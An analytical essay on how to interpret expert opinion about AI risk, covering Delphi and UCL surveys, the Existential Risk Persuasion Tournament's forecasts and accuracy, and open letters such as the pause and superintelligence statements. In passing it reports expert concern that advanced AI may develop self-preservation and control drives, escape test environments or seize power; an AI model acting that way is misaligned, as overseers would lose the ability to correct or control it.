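The Delphi team recruited experts through a database compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, participants' suggestions of colleagues, professional networks, and an online self-nomination form. The team invited 826 people by the first two routes, and 163 completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 panel members therefore came through networks or self-nomination, and nobody knows how many other people saw those invitations and ignored them.

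The panel's ratings can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers as a whole. The panel also included lawyers, policy advisers, consultants and risk managers. Nearly 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Panelists needed a record of work on AI risk to qualify, so they already thought the subject deserved their time. The team that ran the survey accepts that people who volunteer for it may be more worried than other experts.

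The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but the team reports that the bank did not influence the results.

### What a panel average can hide

The probabilities in the Delphi results are means, so a minority with very high estimates can raise them considerably. If 30 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had given an 80% chance of catastrophe and the other 90 had given 2%, the mean would still be 21.5%. A headline saying that experts see a one-in-five chance could therefore report a figure that hardly any of them gave. The experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the worst outcomes are, according to the study.

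The intervals in the table don't solve this problem. They show roughly how far the mean might move with a different sample of similar experts, but not how much the experts disagreed or how close their average is to the truth.

Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. When environmental harm ranks above another risk, part of the reason may be that different people rated it. Someone who has spent years working on a danger may also rate it as more severe than an outsider would.

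The 18 risks overlap and share causes, so they are far from independent, and it would be a mistake to combine them into one figure as if they were. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The authors warn against this inference, and they never asked for the overall chance of a catastrophe. They also treat 10% only as a convenient reference line, since small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

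### Where the rankings agree

The Delphi team also asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. This avoids the problem of different raters, and the order came out differently from the one by severity. Across all the surveys, the leading answers were:

| Question | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, the one thing that worries you most | Malicious use, 10.6% | Misuse, 9.9% | Misinformation, 8.8% |
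| UCL, harms ticked on a list | Misinformation, 77% | Data used without consent, 65% | Cybercrime, 59% |
| AAAI, ethical challenges | Misinformation, 75% | Privacy, 58.75% | Responsibility, 49.38% |
| Delphi, top three concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% | Power centralization, 23.5% | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| Delphi, severity | Dangerous capabilities, 3.49 | Competitive dynamics, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 |

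False information is the most consistent worry, ranking among the top three answers to four of the five questions and fifth in the other. Deliberate harm with AI, whether respondents call it malicious use, cybercrime or weapons, is almost as consistent. These results come from conference-goers, preprint authors and risk specialists, so they are unlikely to depend on any one way of choosing experts. There is still no consensus about which risk comes first, since not much more than a quarter of respondents picked any one risk when they had to choose.

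The same words can also refer to different events. A researcher who ticks "misinformation" may be thinking of fake photographs in an election, while an expert who gives false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe has to imagine something closer to a society that can no longer agree on basic facts.

The UCL survey and the Delphi panel differ most on where they rank power concentration. It was thirteenth in the UCL open question, with 3.9%, but second among the Delphi panel's top concerns. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the Delphi category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which the UCL team counted separately as inequality (3.8%). The panel's policy specialists may also think more about power than the average AI researcher does.

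Privacy ranks high when researchers are given lists of familiar harms, but low when they are asked for their greatest fear or for the most severe outcome. Few researchers mention the dangers of very capable AI unprompted, but when experts have to consider how bad each risk could get within five years, dangerous capabilities rank joint top with weapons. Part of the difference between these results must be due to who was asked, since the UCL survey went to the wider field and the Delphi panel specialised in risk.

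Even the same panel ranked risks differently when asked a different question. The Delphi experts placed unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity. An expert can worry a lot about people relying on a chatbot in a medical emergency without expecting this to kill a million people by 2030.

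## Whether those who know more worry more

People who specialise in AI safety give much higher estimates of the danger than AI researchers in general. The median conference author in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5%. When 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question in February 2026, their median was 25%. If the specialists worry more because they have studied the problem, their estimates deserve more weight than the estimates of people who have never read about it. But if they became specialists because they were already worried, their higher estimates mostly reflect who chooses that career.

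Sceptics could once reply that the people raising the alarm knew little about AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) describes a series of warnings between 2014 and 2018 by prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs who were experts in other fields. Sceptics could no longer make that reply once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to issue warnings too. Yann LeCun knows neural networks just as well as they do and disagrees with them, so technical knowledge alone doesn't determine whether a researcher worries. Knowing the research on safety might still affect how much they worry.

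### How well researchers know the safety literature

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study.

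He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. These are the shares of respondents who had never heard of each idea, or had only heard of it:

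| Idea | Subject | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

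Among respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it. The gaps in safety knowledge also look less striking given that about two in five respondents were unfamiliar with two standard ideas from their own subject.

Respondents who knew the safety ideas tended to worry more, but the link is weak. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one answer that the other can account for. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (about 5% of the variation) and −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (9%). Familiarity with the alignment problem was barely related to either belief. Field therefore overstates the link when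 he concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. The ten safety researchers, who knew the ideas best and worried most, may account for much of the link. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

The relationship between knowledge and worry depended on the kind of knowledge, and it was reversed for machine learning. Respondents who knew about Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on one another, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28).

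Field's headline result is that 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in his table). The statement is mild, since agreeing with it doesn't require a view on how likely a catastrophe is. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They could consistently think the danger is exaggerated but still real enough to concern researchers. Familiarity with the safety ideas was almost unrelated to this answer.

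### Learning or self-selection

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. His correlations can't show this, because he would have found the same ones if worry had led people to the research.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 are worried about AI from the start. Forty of them read the safety literature, as do 20 of the other 800, and the reading changes nobody's mind. Of the 60 readers, 40 are worried, compared with 160 of the 940 non-readers. Readers are about four times as likely to be worried, but only because worried researchers were more likely to read the literature.

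If 170 of the 1,000 were instead worried at the start, and 60 people read the literature for reasons unrelated to worry, about ten of those 60 would already be worried. If the arguments then persuaded 30 of the other 50, a survey taken afterwards would give the same numbers as in the previous case. But here the specialists' worry would be good evidence, because most people who came to the arguments unworried found them convincing.

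Sceptics may also avoid the literature because they find its starting assumptions implausible. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers and have more faith in horoscopes, but astronomers can have good reasons for doubt without knowing the terms. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with roughly what it predicts, that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

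Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate learning from self-selection. He randomly assigned participants one of four texts and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved towards concern, but too little to rule out chance.

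This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of study. A better test would follow students from before they encounter the safety literature until several years afterwards, including those who lose interest.

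### The specialists' own estimates

The 59 specialists attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They did not restrict the question to AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%.

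The specialists' mean risk estimate was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so their expertise has not led them to similar estimates. Their expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the difference. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25.

A conference on existential security will attract people who take the subject seriously. When critics complained that the invitees had similar beliefs, one organiser called this fair for an event about existential risk. Many safety specialists also share a culture and a reading list, so their answers amount to far fewer than 59 independent opinions.

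Some evidence suggests that the specialists were not simply promoting their own speciality. When asked how their community should direct its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI seizing power for itself. Technical safety research came tenth of 14 areas that might need significantly more money. But advocacy and policy came near the top, and some respondents may work on those.

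### Researchers in labs and universities

People who build the most capable systems have a different kind of knowledge. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews about AI taking over AI research, held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of those interviewed worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

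Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other danger worse or leave society too little time to adapt. But the team had recruited 15 of the 25 through papers and workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through contacts and recommendations. Researchers who find the idea silly are unlikely to write papers about it or accept an hour-long interview. Krueger also campaigns on the subject through Evitable. This result is therefore weak evidence of what researchers across the field think, though the reasons participants gave are still useful.

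Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself, but academics were more doubtful than lab researchers that self-improvement would lead to explosive growth. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated researchers, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student argued that language models of the time could not produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

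Lab researchers thought they had learned from being close to the technology. One said that people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years earlier that "just turned out to be false". Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues also heard that the labs are confident because "deep believers" tend to leave universities for them and because they have investors to impress.

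Events since the interviews, especially the mathematical results of autumn 2026, partly support the lab researchers. They suggest that people in the labs had learned something about the pace of progress that many academics had missed. They do not show that progress will become explosive. A shortage of computing power could still prevent that, as participants mentioned in 11 interviews.

### Closeness and certainty

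In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that people at a middle distance from a technology are the most confident in it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them, and had doubts. Managers and officers who relied on the figures were the most confident, while opponents of the missiles were very doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, which gives the theory its name. People sometimes shorten the theory to the claim that those closest to a technology are the least certain, but this leaves out the opponents.

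If the theory applies to AI, people who train models should be less sure about them than the executives who sell them. But in the interviews, the lab researchers were more confident about the path ahead than the academics, which doesn't fit the theory well. We could make it fit by classing lab researchers as committed supporters of a programme, like the missile managers, but then it would fit almost any result. When Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers, she similarly found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings, and the same may be true of lab researchers.

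Uncertainty also affects worry about missiles and AI differently. An engineer who doubts that a missile will hit its target has less faith in the weapon's power, but one who doubts that a powerful AI will follow instructions has more reason to fear it. Geoffrey Irving's 50% estimate comes from this second kind of doubt. We therefore can't infer from the certainty trough whether the people closest to AI should worry more or less.

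Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is largely about how technology changes over long periods, and that technical knowledge is not what divides the two sides. A single technology usually improves quickly and then levels off, a pattern called an S-curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. An engineer can measure whether one method is levelling off, but whether a successor will arrive in time is partly a question about history. Fisher and Severini therefore want a broader definition of expertise. Their argument is weaker for nearer-term questions. For example, the results of autumn 2026 have answered whether current methods can produce original mathematics.

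### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A record of accurate predictions might be a better reason to trust someone than their training or job. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. From June to October they worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

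The organisers offered money for accuracy, but they could not wait until 2100 to pay it. For distant dates, they rewarded participants who best predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives these median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
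| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humanity would defend itself. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could use many methods, including biological weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

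Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a much smaller gap in relative terms. These questions defined extinction differently from the tournament, so the comparison is rough. The two groups' priorities were also closer than their forecasts. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

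Four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing the evidence. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

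In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blamed the format, describing anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and long waits for replies. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the most committed to their views. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). The two groups therefore differed in more than their knowledge of AI and their forecasting skill.

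A smaller project later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks,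 experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

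Worried people can also make good short-term forecasts about AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Their concern evidently did not come from overestimating a year's progress in AI. But people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and the survey had too few unworried participants for a good comparison.

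In the tournament, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on short-term questions were not reliably more or less worried about long-term risk than the rest. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within about two years, so their record is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate. Earlier long-range forecasts are not much help in judging how far such skill extends. Open Philanthropy found that the people who made them rarely stated their confidence, often had little incentive to be accurate, and usually made predictions that nobody could compare with a simple baseline.

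A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is relevant to only part of an extinction forecast, which depends on both how soon very capable AI will arrive and what it will do then. The experts were better on the first point, and superforecasters have good reason to revise their estimates upwards. But even when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was only 1%, so faster progress alone would not bring them to the experts' 6%.

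More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The extinction forecasts for that year will be much less informative if humanity survives, because experts gave survival a 99.98% chance and superforecasters 99.9999%, so it would be almost no evidence for either group.

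## What a signature on an open letter shows

An open letter records only the names of people who accepted its text, unlike a survey, which records answers from people on every side of a question. The letter therefore can't show how many others refused to sign it or never saw it. Letters still greatly influence what the public thinks researchers believe, because they have famous signatories and a clear demand.

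### The main letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised an early and influential letter in January 2015. Its signatories wanted research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The physicist Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, sought common ground between people who thought superintelligence might threaten humanity and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging the field. Both groups could sign because hardly anyone opposes research into avoiding pitfalls.

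In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, FLI asked for much more. Signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, and called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. The labs carried on training. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, as did tens of thousands of others, including Gary Marcus, who has since argued that AI is not going to kill all humans.

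That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". David Krueger had suggested using one sentence because more people would agree to it than to a longer letter. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners, the chief executives of three leading labs and professors from Chinese universities among the signatories. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that neither Meta's leaders nor Yann LeCun, who worked there, had signed. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* page separates scientists from other signatories, with Hinton and Bengio under "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman and Bill Gates under "Other Notable Figures".

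On 22 October 2025 FLI released a statement that opened, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hinton signed it, and so did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Members of the public could also sign, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* page has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

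The signatories want the ban to stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They did not specify whose consensus would count, how close to unanimous it must be or who would declare it. In most policy debates, disagreement among scientists gives governments a reason to wait before regulating. Here it would keep the ban in place, so a small group of unconvinced scientists might block superintelligence for decades. A government that chose its experts mainly from the labs might lift the ban quickly.

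The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's page refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at understanding video might meet the first definition but not the second.

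Frontier lab employees started the most recent of the large letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of that research. One count on the site lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

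People on the other side have also written letters. In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which LeCun and Andrew Ng signed. The signatories accepted that people could misuse openly available models, but argued that openness and outside scrutiny make AI safer than control by a few companies. They wanted openness to be "a global priority", the phrase used in the extinction statement. A researcher could consistently sign both, since neither statement ranks one priority above the other.

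Microsoft coordinated a similar letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which came out four days before *Pacing the Frontier* and defended models that anyone can download and modify. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including NVIDIA and Amazon, and that OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position instead. OpenAI therefore backed both the free release of models and preparations for slowing AI research. The two requests don't contradict each other, although an international slowdown would be harder to enforce if anyone could download a model capable of doing the research.

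### How people who disagree sign the same text

Russell and another signatory gave nearly opposite accounts of the superintelligence statement. Russell called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The other, a scientist writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A government that required a safety case for each new system might satisfy Russell but not the other signatory.

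The lab employees who signed differ at least as much. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the world to have the option of an indefinite ban on AI development. But Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Jacob Coxon, whose warning about human extinction spread widely that September, had also signed the text.

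Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development stopped, went through the letter clause by clause. He objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models breaking out of test environments today or to future machines wiping out humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and replies that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He would have preferred a clearer text, but thinks many of the signatories would not have signed if it had used the word "stop".

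This bargain explains how two observers could describe the same letter so differently to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, saw "such strong consensus" across rival companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Both can be right, because the signatories agreed that the world should have a way to slow down but not on whether to use it.

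A signature is good evidence only that the signatory accepts the weakest reasonable reading of the text. For the extinction statement, that reading is roughly that the risk is real and deserves serious effort. The statement gives no probability and doesn't commit signatories to licensing, a pause or any other law. To attribute more to someone, we need that person's own words.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

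Even the weakest interpretation of a signature can be too strong. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter mentioned.

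Some signatories wanted a pause. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought one would be "a particularly wise decision" and hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Others mainly wanted to draw the attention of governments or the public to the issue. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Baeza-Yates signed because he thought the names already on the list made the letter likely to have an impact.

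A survey respondent usually answers without knowing what colleagues have said, but a person deciding whether to sign an open letter can often see who has already signed. Later signatures are therefore partly a response to earlier ones, and a thousand names provide less evidence than a thousand independent judgements. Organisers may not mind, because they often want people to see how many others share a concern. The Center for AI Safety hoped its statement would create "common knowledge" of the number of experts who take severe risks seriously, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, used the same term to explain why he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

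The interviewees also had very different worries. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared human extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Vardi told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us." He worried about political polarisation, fraudulent emails and the loss of office jobs. Most interviewees mentioned jobs, and several mentioned the concentration of power in a few companies. All the interviewees agreed that AI development was going too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the free market.

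These signatories also agreed on little when they discussed remedies. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, signed the letter demanding a pause but did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. He wanted outsiders to be able to inspect how companies trained their models. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, also signed, and they raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

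About a quarter of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec contacted replied, and the students didn't report how many gave each reason for signing. The study therefore can't show what proportion of the letter's signatories wanted a pause, but a few clear examples are enough to show that some people signed despite rejecting the letter's main demand.

The timing could also have affected the answers. Most of the dated interviews took place in late April and early May, a month or more after the letter came out, when the labs were obviously not going to pause. People who had hoped for a pause in March may have preferred to remember never expecting one. But this would not explain Vardi's disagreement with the letter's text or Baeza-Yates's objection to its reasons.

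### A count of names has no denominator

In FLI's press release for the superintelligence statement, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans opposed a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The 95% figure comes from a poll in which 5% of respondents supported the unregulated status quo. On a more direct question about superintelligence in the same poll, 64% opposed developing it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll had a known number of respondents, but the claim about experts is based on a list of signatories, with no count of the experts who did not sign.

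*Pacing the Frontier* allows a rough calculation, because its signatories had to work for a limited group of companies. Mowshowitz reproduces figures compiled by the researcher Andrew Trask, who searched the letter's website for each company's name and compared the totals with LinkedIn staff numbers on the day it appeared:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
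| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Searching a web page may count people twice if they signed and also left a comment. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on GitHub the same day, gives slightly lower totals of 533, 330 and 191, which still come to 4% of the three companies' staff. "More than a thousand AI insiders" and "one in 25 employees" therefore describe the same result.

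The choice of denominator matters more than any double counting. The Google signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but the staff figure of about 10,000 is far too small for Google as a whole. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The 199 signatories are about 0.1% of that total.

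Not all the signatories are researchers. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, and many people gave no job title. Suppose that researchers made up a third of Anthropic's staff but two thirds of its signatories. About 364 of roughly 1,856 researchers would then have signed, or 20%, twice the share for the company as a whole. These proportions are invented, but the same calculation with the real ones would show much more about researchers than the published total does. Senior people seem to have signed at a higher rate. Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed.

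Many of the other 96% may have agreed with the letter. Some never saw it, some were on holiday, and some never sign anything. The signatures don't show how many employees agreed, because nobody knows how likely a sympathetic employee was to sign. If a tenth of those who agreed signed, about 42% of the staff at the three companies agreed, but if half of them signed, the figure is only about 8%.

Employees who haven't signed the letter don't necessarily oppose it. The letter had 1,134 names on 28 July, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. Counting every non-signer as a dissenter on the first day would have been wrong for most or all of the 190 people who signed within a week.

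People also decline to sign letters when they are more worried than the organisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign it either, but he signed the extinction statement two months later, after he had left.

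The survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that the extinction statement's list of signatories must leave out many people who were seriously concerned. If 300 of the signatories had been conference authors, they would have been 1.5% of the 20,066 researchers the team contacted later that year. Yet 47% of those who answered the survey's most common extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. Many researchers did not answer the survey, and giving a high probability is not the same as supporting the statement, but the gap is too large for these caveats to explain.

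Asking a sample of people whether they agree with a letter's wording shows what proportion agree, which a list of signatures can't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports three surveys that used the extinction sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. At the Harvard book event in 2026, 93% of the matched respondents agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards. The groups and dates differ too much for a precise comparison. Asking a random sample of AI researchers the same question would be more informative than collecting another thousand signatures.

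Occasionally, almost everyone who could sign a letter does. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, though many employees owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. No letter about AI risk has been signed by close to that share of a lab's staff.

### Whether signatories have something to gain

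Critics make two accusations about letters that lab leaders sign. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. The other is hype, meaning that the warnings are marketing. A lab might want alarming headlines without wanting new rules, so evidence for one accusation isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

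Both came up again in July 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that some academics and people in the industry suspected leading companies were turning to regulation because rivals were catching up. The AI Daily Brief lists further complaints, including virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The signatories reply to the last complaint that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. That explains why they want a collective agreement, but any lab could also use the same argument indefinitely to justify continuing.

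*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful case against Amodei, who called for a slowdown that September. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In his summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay" the share sale.

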